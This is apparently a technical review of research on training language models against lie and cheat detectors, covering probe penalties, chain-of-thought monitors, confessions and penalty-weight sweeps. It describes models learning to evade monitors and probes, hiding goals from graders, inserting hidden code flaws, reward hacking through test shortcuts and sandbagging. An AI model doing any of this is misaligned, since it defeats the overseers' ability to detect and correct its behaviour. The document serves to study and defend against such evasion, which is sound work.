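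Accidentally penalising a small share of a model's reasoning may do damage that general measurements miss. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded reasoning during training. The affected grader was used in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a hypothetical case in which the model mentions misaligned goals in one in a thousand of those rollouts, or 15 in every million overall, and loses reward each time. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goals while its reasoning stayed just as informative about everything else, so an overall score for how well the reasoning can be monitored wouldn't change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons.

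### Whether training finds the evasive lie

The main reply to the pessimistic view is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy produces. If the seller in the table never told a subtle lie, training would replace blunt lies with honesty. Byrnes makes a similar point about a setup in which reward wouldn't directly create a deceptive plan that doesn't set off a probe, but would reinforce one that occurred by chance. A plan that only partly avoids detection might also earn some reward, in which case training could reach full evasion by small steps.

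Whether training misses a rare evasive lie depends on how many outputs are sampled. The longer runs in Wong and colleagues' experiments sample 16 × 16 × 400 = 102,400 outputs. An evasive lie that occurs once in 10,000 outputs will turn up about ten times in such a run, while one that occurs once in 10 million has only about a 1% chance of appearing at all. Once a lie does occur, its initial rarity gives limited protection. Subtle lies that started at 0.01% of the seller's answers instead of 1% would take only about twice as long to become as common as honest answers. GRPO also reinforces rare successes strongly. An output that earns a point when the other 15 in its group earn nothing gets a score of about +3.9.

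Mowshowitz accepts that evasion is harder for a model to find than compliance. He expects a little training pressure to stop the misconduct and much more to teach the model to fool the monitor. The table shows the same order. If this account is right, a short training run that ends in honesty is weak evidence about a longer one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, lists as an open question whether models always learn the most rewarded strategy in the end, or might avoid it permanently if they never try it.

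Developers can also make it harder for a model to find ways to evade detection. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code while evading detectors. The model used its reasoning to get past a detector that read only the code, and also one that read both the reasoning and the code. When Anthropic trained it against both at once, it couldn't use its reasoning to improve its success rate without setting off the second detector. In the condition above, another detector helps if it raises dᵢ for lies that the first one misses, so one that misses the same lies would help little.

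### The case for studying training on internals

Some researchers think that Mowshowitz's rule is too broad. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, argues that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's outputs but forbid training on its internals. Whether training on internals is acceptable depends on facts that nobody has yet established. Internals may also make it easier to specify some things that developers want, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing it is being watched. Nanda also doubts that a test worth protecting exists yet, and doesn't trust any current lie detector.

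Bronson Schoen objected that developers need to keep a detector in reserve. A developer who trains on behaviour can check the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can check the internals. If a developer trains directly on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the obvious possibility is that the internals now conceal it, and there is nothing left to check. Schoen also expects companies to use any technique that helps until somebody proves that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that if one type of probe stops working, another may still work.

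Nanda worries more about repeatedly retraining the probe during the run than about training against a fixed probe, after which a developer can probably train a new one. Retraining would probably make the penalty more effective, but it could also produce a model whose internals no probe can read. Nanda is also less concerned when the probe affects only the reward than when the training program calculates directly which changes to the activations would lower the probe's score. A commenter suspected the reverse, because evasion learned through rewards might work against more probes.

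Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether new probes can still detect toxicity after a model is trained against a probe. They used DPO to train a small model, Gemma-3-1B, to prefer responses that a probe rated less toxic, then trained new probes on the resulting model. The new probes had a 0.926 chance of scoring a toxic response above a harmless one, compared with 0.770 after similar training against a classifier that read only the text. Guessing would give 0.5. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%. However, the experiment did not reward the model for staying toxic, so it had little to gain from evading the probe.

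A second experiment in the paper comes closer to the seller's situation, because the model learned to imitate toxic comments while the probe penalised it for toxicity. The penalty had little effect: 35% of responses were toxic with it and 38% without it. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new probes scored between 0.957 and 0.973, about the same as without the penalty. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and call the results noisy. Toxicity is also easier to see in a response than a lie, which may look just like an honest answer.

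Probes also remained useful in *Features as Rewards* (2026), which used them to reward a model for correcting or retracting its own hallucinations. After training, the monitoring system still caught 56% of the model's hallucinations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) points out that the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so changes in the trained model's own activations couldn't affect their readings. It adds that honest behaviour was easy for the model to discover in this task, because it could state what it knew and admit ignorance otherwise. The house seller doesn't have that option when the buyer wants a quiet house.

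*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* would allow training on internals as long as developers validate with other measures that are uncorrelated with those used in training. In the last row of the table, a reserve detector that flagged 80% of subtle lies would flag about 77% of outputs, and the developer would see at once that training had failed. But a detector not used in training isn't necessarily independent. Wong and colleagues found that when a policy learned to evade one judge, three judges it had never trained against also became much less accurate.

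## The view that honesty should be rewarded separately from the task

A penalty leaves the reward for a successful lie in place and is meant to outweigh it. Some researchers would rather remove the conflict, so that the model doesn't have to give up any reward to be honest. After the model answers, a developer can ask it for a separate account of what it did and reward that account based only on whether it is true. Alternatively, the developer can change the task reward so that misleading the listener no longer earns anything.

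### A report with its own reward

OpenAI calls such accounts *confessions* and introduced them in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure, which would work as follows in the house task. The seller talks to the buyer and either earns its point or doesn't. The training program then sends a system message asking for a report. The report must list every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. That score affects only the training of the report and doesn't change the answer's reward.

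Suppose that the scorer accepts 90% of honest reports and 50% of false ones, and that an accepted report earns 1 point.

| What the seller tells the buyer | What it reports afterwards | Reward for the answer | Average reward for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The area is noisy | It told the truth | 0 | 0.9 |
| The area is peaceful | It misled the buyer | 1 | 0.9 |
| The area is peaceful | It told the truth | 1 | 0.5 |

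A seller that has lied earns 0.4 more by admitting the lie than by denying it. If the admission triggered an honesty penalty of 2 instead, the seller would earn more by denying the lie.

In general, honest reporting earns more reward on average than false reporting if the scorer accepts honest reports more often than false ones. The gain from lying, G, doesn't affect this, because the seller keeps it whether its report is honest or false. The condition is therefore the earlier one, (d − f)λ > G, with G set to zero.

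The scorer can therefore be quite easy to fool. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, imagine a programming problem that the model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of cheating its way through, so cheating earns more reward. But even if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the scorer, an honest one earns more as long as the scorer can verify it more than half the time. They expect that it can, because a model that cheated can show how it did so, which gives the scorer one specific claim to check instead of a whole program to search for faults.

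Ordinary training on outcomes tends to discourage models from admitting failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. Admissions of failure occur in failed attempts, so when GRPO makes the words of a failed attempt less likely, it makes the admission less likely too. It did so in all 517 groups where the effect could arise. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting the admission from the penalty for the wrong answer raised the rate of admissions by 19 percentage points on average. Confession training also keeps the reward for honesty separate from the reward for the task.

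### What the experiments found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke scheming, cheating, hallucination and disregard for instructions. Averaged across the tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. OpenAI describes this as a share of all answers, so if half of the answers had broken the instructions, 8.8% of the violations would have gone unconfessed. Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no chain of thought before answering.

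Another experiment used a judge that was easy to fool. The tasks prescribed the number of words in each sentence, and a weaker model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the confessions. In one task, a letter from a chef had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures, but the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of them. This fits the prediction that training can favour honest reporting even when the scorer is poor. Measuring how much the confession reward contributed would require a comparison with a run that learned the same trick without it.

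Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say so plainly and less likely to say that it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training made little difference. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. In most of the failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but a developer would most want to know the motive.

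These tests tempt the model to misbehave in its answer, but they may not give it any reason to lie in its report. The shift from unsure reports to plain admissions could mean that the model became more thorough, without having been dishonest before. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) gave the model more reason to lie when reporting. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked, then gave the model a hidden objective to pursue without a monitor noticing. The prompt pressed the model to conceal this objective, but the model tended to reveal it when questioned. However, the model learned from examples of honest admissions, so it couldn't discover by trial and error which false reports a scorer would accept.

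### Reports that are accurate but incomplete

The condition for honest reporting, like the condition for honest answers, has to hold for each kind of falsehood the model can produce. Suppose the seller avoided a question about noise by praising the bakery. An honest report would have to explain that this left a false impression, but a scorer might judge the remark about the bakery harmless and accept such a report only 80% of the time. If it accepts 90% of reports that admit only a trivial fault, such as talking too long, training will favour trivial confessions.

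Barak and colleagues argue that the more flagrant and deliberate the misbehaviour, the easier it should be to provide convincing evidence of it. This is reassuring about disabled tests and invented backyards, but less so about misleading hints, the kind of deception that pessimists expect penalties to encourage. Barak and colleagues also accept that a model may answer developers' questions honestly and still not mention things the developers didn't know to ask about.

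*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects that confession training depends on models recognising their own defects and disclosing them. OpenAI's results support the concern about recognition, since the model mostly failed to confess to mistakes it hadn't noticed. This matters less for detecting lies, because a seller that doesn't know its statement is false isn't lying.

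In reply to worries about the scorer, OpenAI says that confessions are meant for cases where developers can't reliably identify violations, since otherwise they could penalise the violations directly. OpenAI thinks a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a coherent invention that convinces the scorer, but calls this a key assumption and the work a proof of concept. Because the scorer doesn't need to know the right answer, Barak and colleagues suggest adding confessions to all of a model's reinforcement learning, so that the model doesn't learn to confess only when a situation looks like a safety test.

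### Two rewards and one set of weights

The answer and the confession have separate rewards, but the same network produces both. An update that makes the model more likely to lie to the buyer could also make its confessions less honest.

Feng and colleagues show how much a model's reporting of its failures can change when training rewards only the task. Across 20 runs of the same training procedure, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Admissions rose from the starting model's level in half of the runs and fell in the other half. A developer couldn't have predicted how honest the model from a particular run would be from how many puzzles it solved.

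Hochberg found a more systematic effect in simulations of a small network. The training penalised detected cheating and rewarded honest reports that a task couldn't be solved. In theory, such reports should replace concealed cheating if the reward is large enough. But they hadn't done so by the end of training in about half of the runs with the simplest training algorithm and all of the runs with Adam, a widely used one. Hochberg argues that the network learned not to report solvable tasks as unsolvable, because solving them earned more reward, and that this also made it less likely to report unsolvable ones. Rewarding reports before introducing the penalty prevented the problem in nearly all runs. The result shows that shared weights can interfere with honesty, but they may not do so in confession training, because a confession follows the answer rather than replacing it as these reports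 do.

There are reasons to expect confessions to be more stable than the admissions Feng and colleagues measured. When they gave their models no rule about when to use the phrase "Thanks for the question", its frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A confession is likewise explicitly prompted, and it also has its own reward. Barak and colleagues see a further advantage in using the same weights for the answer and the confession, because the model can then draw on the internal activations that produced its answer, which an outside monitor reading the chain of thought can't access.

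A separate reporter could keep this access without its training changing the answers. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) put an "honest persona" in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the main model writes its answer. The developer then switches it on, and the persona reviews the answer and gives a verdict of pass or fail. The developer can make the persona as suspicious as they like, since it can't affect the answer.

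Dietz and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. The model never admitted to exploiting them without the adapter, but with it, the persona flagged 96.6% of the bad responses and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary copy of Llama, which didn't know about the invented biases, flagged only 46.1% of the bad responses, so the persona was probably using knowledge inside the model and not just clues in the text. In some reviews, it named the bias that the model had exploited. A second version, whose training data left out all topics related to reward hacking, flagged 96.3% of the bad responses. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once, and the main model didn't change afterwards, so it is unknown whether a reporter stays accurate while reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy.

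A developer could use an adapter to correct answers as well as to report on them. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of the seller's answers. Penalising the policy for these flags might teach it to evade the monitor. The developer could instead train an adapter to rewrite flagged answers without changing the policy's weights. The monitor would still catch the original answers. Some of the rewritten answers might still mislead buyers in ways the monitor misses, but the developer would know which 5% to examine by other means.

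### Ignoring reward earned through the buyer's beliefs

A confession comes too late for the buyer, who has already heard that the street is quiet. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. If the developer penalises every lie that the seller confesses to, the seller again has a reason not to confess. To prevent the lie without a penalty, the developer would have to change the reward for the answer.

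Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define deception in terms of cause and effect, which suggests where to make the change. According to *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), a speaker deceives a listener about a proposition if the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener falsely believes the proposition, and the speaker doesn't believe it. Each condition can be tested through behaviour. The buyer believes that the street is quiet if they act as they would after observing a quiet street, and would have acted differently after observing a noisy one. The seller intends to bring about the viewing if it would be content to answer honestly were the viewing guaranteed anyway. A seller meets the whole definition if it knows about the noise, calls the street quiet to get a viewing, and succeeds.

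In this example, the seller's words earn reward by changing what the buyer believes and then does. A *path-specific objective* removes the reward earned this way. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give the example of an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. A shortcut earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and an ordinary agent learns to push them into the river. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the reward as if the person always stayed on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will still use the shortcut.

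In the house example, the developer picks a default, such as the seller saying nothing about noise, and estimates how the buyer would then behave. If 30% of buyers would book a viewing in that case, the seller gets a reward of 0.3 whether it calls the street quiet, admits that it's noisy or says nothing, so lying doesn't raise its reward. But neither does telling a buyer who wants a garage that the house has one.

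Sahbane and colleagues show this drawback in a small game where a speaker sees a number and a listener bets on it after hearing the speaker's message. The speaker usually earns reward when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the listener. With the path-specific objective, the speaker's message has no effect on its reward, so it doesn't learn to lie or to tell the truth. An alternative, *shielding*, which rejects any new policy that meets the definition of deception, found the best honest policy. However, it had to start from a policy known to be safe and check every possible situation, which isn't feasible in open conversation.

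Removing the incentive also doesn't stop lies that the model tells for other reasons. In a simulation of content recommendation by Farquhar and colleagues, a path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, because even random recommendations changed what users liked. Similarly, a seller that calls noisy streets "lively" out of habit could keep doing it, since honesty would earn no more.

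### Repairing the task reward

A less drastic change is to keep rewarding the seller for influencing the buyer, but only when the influence turns out well for the buyer. Liang, Hu and colleagues did this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS* (2025). Only the assistant could see the features of the three products on offer. A larger model played the customer, who asked questions, decided what to buy and rated the assistant. When the customer gave the rating straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the customer asked for a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant falsely claimed that two of the options had it.

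Liang and colleagues then simulated what happened after the purchase and showed the customer the result before asking for a rating. The assistant trained on these ratings admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution, and the real value of purchases became positive. It also answered general questions on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, more accurately than the assistant trained on immediate ratings. This method works only if the assistant's claims don't influence the simulated outcome, because otherwise the assistant could earn reward by distorting the outcome too.

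The house seller could earn 1 point for a viewing the buyer is glad they made, lose 1 for a viewing they regret, and earn 0 if the buyer stays away. The seller would then lose a point for calling a noisy street quiet once the buyer heard the traffic, but would earn 0 for being honest. The developer wouldn't need a lie detector or a penalty weight. But suppose only 30% of buyers notice the noise, because most viewings take place on quiet Sundays. A lie then earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so the seller again does better by lying. Buyers can miss lies, just as a detector can. In the shopping experiment, showing the customer part of the outcome narrowed the gap between satisfaction and real value, and showing all of it aligned the two.

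Hochberg's model supports repair over penalties in principle. If cheating earns nothing whether or not the monitor detects it, hiding it only leaves the model being trained worse off, so training never favours concealment. Attempts to cheat may fade slowly, though, if they leave that model only slightly worse off. Screening, which drops flagged outputs from training, is weaker because lies the monitor misses still earn reward.

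Hochberg adds that developers repair the flaws that their monitors reveal, so repeated repairs may still favour cheating that the monitors can't see. Confessions could help developers find some of the flaws that monitors miss. If a seller reports that it won a viewing by calling a noisy street quiet, the developer learns that the reward encourages it to mislead buyers, and can fix the reward without penalising the admission.

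## How the penalty weight changes deception and task performance

If the break-even condition is right, the policy should switch abruptly from deception to honesty as λ rises past a certain value. Testing this takes a *sweep*, a set of training runs that differ only in λ. One of the first experiments with a probe penalty, Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), used only one weight, set so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward. They asked a model to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. They scored each comment with a reward model, subtracted λ times a probe's score for sycophancy, and kept the best of up to 32 comments. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, but less with the penalty. The model itself was fixed, so it could not learn to evade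 the probe.

In the most thorough sweep of the penalty weight λ so far, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 200 programming problems. The prompt permitted shortcuts. At each of 120 steps, GRPO compared eight attempts at one problem. An attempt earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus λ times a probe's score from 0 to 1. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 60 other problems, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each passing program had cheated.

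The experiments compared two probes. The generation probe, as it is called here, reads the activations that the model computes as it writes the code. The self-report probe needs an extra pass through the model. The input for that pass is the finished program followed by the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", and the probe reads the activations at the end.

| λ | Training problems | Cheating share of passes, generation probe | Cheating share of passes, self-report probe | Honest passes per attempt, generation probe | Honest passes per attempt, self-report probe |
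|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | mixed | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | mixed | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 2 | ordinary | 2.4% | 15.5% | 28.7% | 29.2% |
| 10 | ordinary | 4.7% | 3.8% | 28.7% | 26.7% |
| 10 | mixed | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing programs cheated, and 5–8% of attempts passed without cheating. The figures average all tests from step 20 to step 120, so they include the period when the policy was still changing. With the self-report probe at λ = 2, for example, the cheating share had fallen to 0.6% by step 120. A later version of the generation probe, trained on more complete labels, gave a cheating share of 3.0% at λ = 2 and 1.5% at λ = 10 on the ordinary problems.

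The runs in the table used different problem sets (second column), so comparisons between them need caution. The mixed set added copies of the problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so that only a shortcut could pass. Jiang and colleagues ran λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 only on the mixed set and λ = 2 only on the ordinary one. The fall from about 30% to 2% therefore coincides with both a heavier penalty and a switch to problems that gave the policy less incentive to cheat. The choice of problems made little difference at λ = 10, but it could matter more when the penalty is weak.

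The penalty lowered the measured pass rate but improved real performance. On the ordinary problems, the unpenalised policy passed the visible tests in roughly 56% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the policy trained with the generation probe at λ = 10. But the share of attempts that passed honestly and also passed the hidden tests rose from 5.1% to 17.4%. The penalty had the same effect on a larger model, Qwen3-14B. At λ = 10, its cheating share fell from 95.9% to 4.0%, and its honest passes rose from 3.8% to 37.6% of attempts.

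### Why the change comes near λ = 1

A shortcut that passes the tests and gets the maximum probe score earns a reward of 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight. An honest program that fails the tests earns 0 if the probe doesn't flag it. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut earns 0.5, which is more than the honest failure, but at λ = 2 it earns −1, which is less. This comparison matters because an honest failure is the only alternative to cheating on a problem the model can't solve, and about two-thirds of the penalised policies' attempts failed the tests.

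The probes' actual scores put the break-even point above 1. In the λ = 1 runs, the generation probe gave passing shortcuts an average score of 0.89 and failed attempts 0.05. A failed attempt then earns more than a shortcut only if λ is above 1/(0.89 − 0.05), or about 1.19. The self-report probe's averages were 0.67 and 0.13, so its threshold is about 1.85. This higher threshold fits the higher rates of cheating with the self-report probe at λ = 1 and λ = 2.

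It doesn't fit the results at λ = 0.5. There, the generation probe gave shortcuts higher scores than the self-report probe did (0.88 against 0.69), yet the policies trained with it cheated far more. The gap in cheating grew with further training, to 95% against 41% over steps 140–240. Jiang and colleagues do not explain this.

Longer training also changed the results at λ = 1. Over steps 260–360, the policies trained with the generation probe had stopped cheating completely, and 21.3% of their attempts passed honestly. Those trained with the self-report probe cheated in 50.9% of their passes and passed honestly in 12.5% of attempts, though individual runs varied widely. So a weight that looks too small after 120 steps may be enough after 360. The generation-probe result is surprising because λ = 1 is below the estimated threshold of 1.19, but that threshold compares shortcuts only with failures,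 while GRPO also compares them with honest passes.

### What a heavier penalty does within a group

Suppose that GRPO samples eight attempts at a problem: one honest pass, three honest failures and four shortcuts that pass the tests. Each shortcut gets a probe score of 1, and each honest attempt gets 0. At λ = 2, the rewards are 1 for the honest pass, 0 for each failure and −1 for each shortcut. Their mean is −0.375 and their standard deviation is about 0.696, so the honest pass gets a normalised score of 1.375/0.696, or about 1.98. The same calculation at other weights gives these normalised scores.

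| λ | Honest pass | Honest failure | Flagged shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| 0.5 | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.38 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| 10 | +1.16 | +0.94 | −1.00 |

At λ = 0.5, training still makes the shortcuts more likely. At λ = 1, shortcuts and failures both get a reward of 0, but the honest pass raises the group's average above 0, so training makes the shortcuts less likely. This may be how the policy eventually stopped cheating in the longer runs at λ = 1. This effect requires some honest passes, because in a group of only shortcuts and failures, every reward would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

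Past a certain point, a heavier penalty adds almost no deterrence and weakens the training signal for the task. Raising λ from 2 to 10 lowers the shortcut's score only from −0.90 to −1.00, and no weight can push it below −1 in this group. The same change shrinks the gap between the scores for passing honestly and failing honestly from 1.44 to 0.22, so the update trains the policy not to cheat but does little to train it to solve the problem.

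Girgis and colleagues' formula for the effective weight predicts this levelling-off. *GDPO* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which two outputs with rewards of 0 and 1 get the same normalised scores as two outputs with rewards of 0 and 2.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a model that earns 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. In the extreme case where seven of eight outputs decline and the eighth gives a wrong answer, that answer gets a score of −2.65 whether λ is 1 or 10, so raising the penalty has no effect. They confirmed this by training a small component to decide whether Qwen2.5-1.5B should answer. When answers were rare, weights of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect. A single flagged lie in a group of eight would also get −2.65 at any weight if the seven honest answers all earned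 the same reward.

The task signal disappears only while flagged shortcuts remain in the group. If all eight attempts are honest and one passes, the pass scores +2.65 and each failure scores −0.38 at any λ, provided the probe raises no false alarms. This is probably why Jiang and colleagues found no loss from the heavier penalty within 120 steps. With the generation probe, honest passes made up 28.7% of attempts on the ordinary problems at both λ = 2 and λ = 10.

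### Two ways a heavy penalty failed

With the self-report probe, the heavier penalty eventually reduced the policy's task performance. In the second half of the 120-step runs at λ = 10, honest programs that passed the ordinary problems received an average penalty of 1.99 points, about twice the reward for passing. Jiang and colleagues continued ten of these runs to step 360. The share of attempts that ended without any program rose from 41% to 90%, and honest passes fell from 18.5% to 2.2%. The policies no longer cheated, so the training would have looked successful if judged only by the cheating rate.

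With the generation probe, the penalty on honest passes averaged only 0.05 points, and 21.8% of attempts still passed honestly at step 360. The loss of honest passes also depended on the penalty weight, λ. At λ = 2, the self-report probe's penalty on honest programs reached about 0.75 points late in training, less than the reward for passing, and honest passes stayed at 16.8% over steps 260–360. Refitting the self-report probe on the more complete labels also prevented the collapse at λ = 10, with 26.2% honest passes over the same steps. A heavy penalty is therefore safe only if the probe gives honest work very low scores and continues to do so as the policy changes.

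The other failure was evasion, which occurred when Jiang and colleagues penalised the policy at λ = 10 with a detector that looked only at which words and word pairs appeared in the program. The detector could rely on comments, since 93% of the cheating programs in one part of their original data named the shortcut in a comment. During training the policy largely stopped writing such comments. At first, the detector had a 96% chance of scoring a shortcut above an honest program. By step 240 the chance was 14%, so it usually gave the honest program the higher score. Cheating rose again to 46% of the passing programs in training, and the detector scored 339 of those 344 shortcuts below 0.5. The generation probe, which was not used in these runs, flagged 96% of the same shortcuts.

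Raising λ further would have made this worse, because the detector now penalised honest programs more than shortcuts. But a detector that reads only the finished program can still work. Another detector used 22 features of the files, including whether the expected outputs appeared in the code. With this detector as the penalty, only 1.2% of passes were cheats over steps 140–240. A policy can't remove memorised answers as easily as it can delete a comment, because a program that prints them has to contain them.

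### Sweeps that penalise wrong answers

Experiments that vary the penalty weight on factual questions show its effect more clearly, although they penalise errors instead of lies. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If q is the chance that an answer is right, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, so it scores better than declining when q is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% at λ = 1 and 91% at λ = 10.

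The first experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The penalty weight λ was set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20, and almost nothing else changed between runs. Wrong answers fell from around 15% at λ = 0 to below 2% at λ = 1, so heavier penalties could reduce them only slightly further. At λ = 20 the model declined every puzzle.

With a larger model on harder mathematics problems, the curve was more gradual.

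| λ | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The first unit of penalty removed nearly half of the errors and reduced correct answers by about one percentage point. The next nine units reduced errors by another 3.5 points and correct answers by about 25 points. One would expect a gradual curve when q varies between problems, because each increase in λ makes the model decline the problems whose q now falls below the threshold.

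The puzzle runs also show that a short sweep can be misleading. At λ = 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300. But a model may not always recover like this. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed penalty for errors can make a model decline so often early in training that all the outputs in a group earn the same reward and learning stops.

Two features of these experiments limit the comparison with lying. Mohamadi and colleagues compared each answer with a known solution, so they had a nearly perfect detector. On the puzzles, they also used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so heavier penalties were not scaled down.

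### What a sweep on lying would need

The gain from lying differs between prompts, so the curve for lying may look more like the one for mathematics than like a single step. Suppose a seller's lies gain 0.5 with some buyers, 1 with others and 2 with the rest, and the detector has d = 0.6 and f = 0.05. Honesty becomes the better policy at λ = 0.91 for the first group, 1.82 for the second and 3.64 for the third. A sweep that pooled all the buyers would show a gradual decline in lying, even if the break-even condition held exactly for each group. An experimenter would therefore have to measure the gain from lying separately for each type of prompt and test several weights on either side of each predicted threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that the payoff ratio at which models turned honest also depended on the rate of honest success.

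The unpenalised runs would need enough training to learn to lie. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of GRPO raised the deception rate by only two percentage points when the reward favoured business goals, and lowered it by two when the reward favoured honesty. Neither change was distinguishable from chance. With effects this small, a sweep over penalty weights couldn't show how deception or task performance changes with the weight.

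The house sale would be a suitable task, because Abdulhai and colleagues already combine a reward for the sale with a deception penalty over the whole conversation, and the facts about the house are known. Every weight would need the same buyers, the same prompts that don't give permission to lie, and many runs. Jiang and colleagues used between 8 and 16 runs per setting for most comparisons, and the difference between their two probes at λ = 1 still had a margin of error of more than 25 percentage points. Running the sweep with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation would show how much of any flattening comes from the algorithm.

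The experimenter would also have to test the policies on new buyers. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) varied the weight of a different reward, one for steering a listener's beliefs in persuasion dialogues. With the heaviest weight, the policy looked best in training, but its success rate on new cases fell from 25.0% to 17.5% between steps 60 and 80.

The sweep would also have to count flagged lies, unflagged lies, misleading omissions and refusals separately, using the known facts instead of the detector that supplies the penalty. If all forms of deception fell at the predicted weights and stayed low as training continued, that would strongly support the optimistic view. If flagged lies fell while unflagged lies or misleading omissions rose with λ, the heavier penalty would only have changed how the model deceives.

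## How the success rate of honest answers decides between honesty and bluffing

The gain from lying, G, depends partly on how well a model does when it is honest. Suppose the house seller can admit that the street is noisy and suggest a quieter house, and earns a reward if the buyer likes it. The better the seller becomes at finding suitable houses, the less it gains by lying. Training can therefore change G even when the penalty and the detector stay the same. *Honesty Is a Race*, by Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov (2026), isolates this effect by studying rewards without a lie detector.

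In the coding task, a model must label a Python function CORRECT or BUGGY. If it answers BUGGY, it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program then checks. Tests can't prove that a function has no bugs, so CORRECT earns a reward of b on any function. BUGGY earns r if the counterexample works and nothing otherwise. When the function is buggy, answering CORRECT is a *bluff* and answering BUGGY is an *attempt*. The success rate p is the share of attempts that work, measured before reinforcement learning begins.

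### The comparison within one group

Bottman and Oblomkov used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a bluff earns b = 0.6, a successful honest attempt earns r = 1, and honest attempts succeed with probability p = 0.5. If eight answers about a buggy function include two bluffs and six honest attempts, three of which succeed, the average reward is (2 × 0.6 + 3 × 1)/8 = 0.525. Each bluff earns 0.075 more than this and the attempts earn 0.025 less on average, so the update makes bluffing more likely. At p = 0.7, the expected group average rises to 0.675. A bluff then earns 0.075 less than the average and an attempt is expected to earn 0.025 more, so the expected update makes bluffing less likely.

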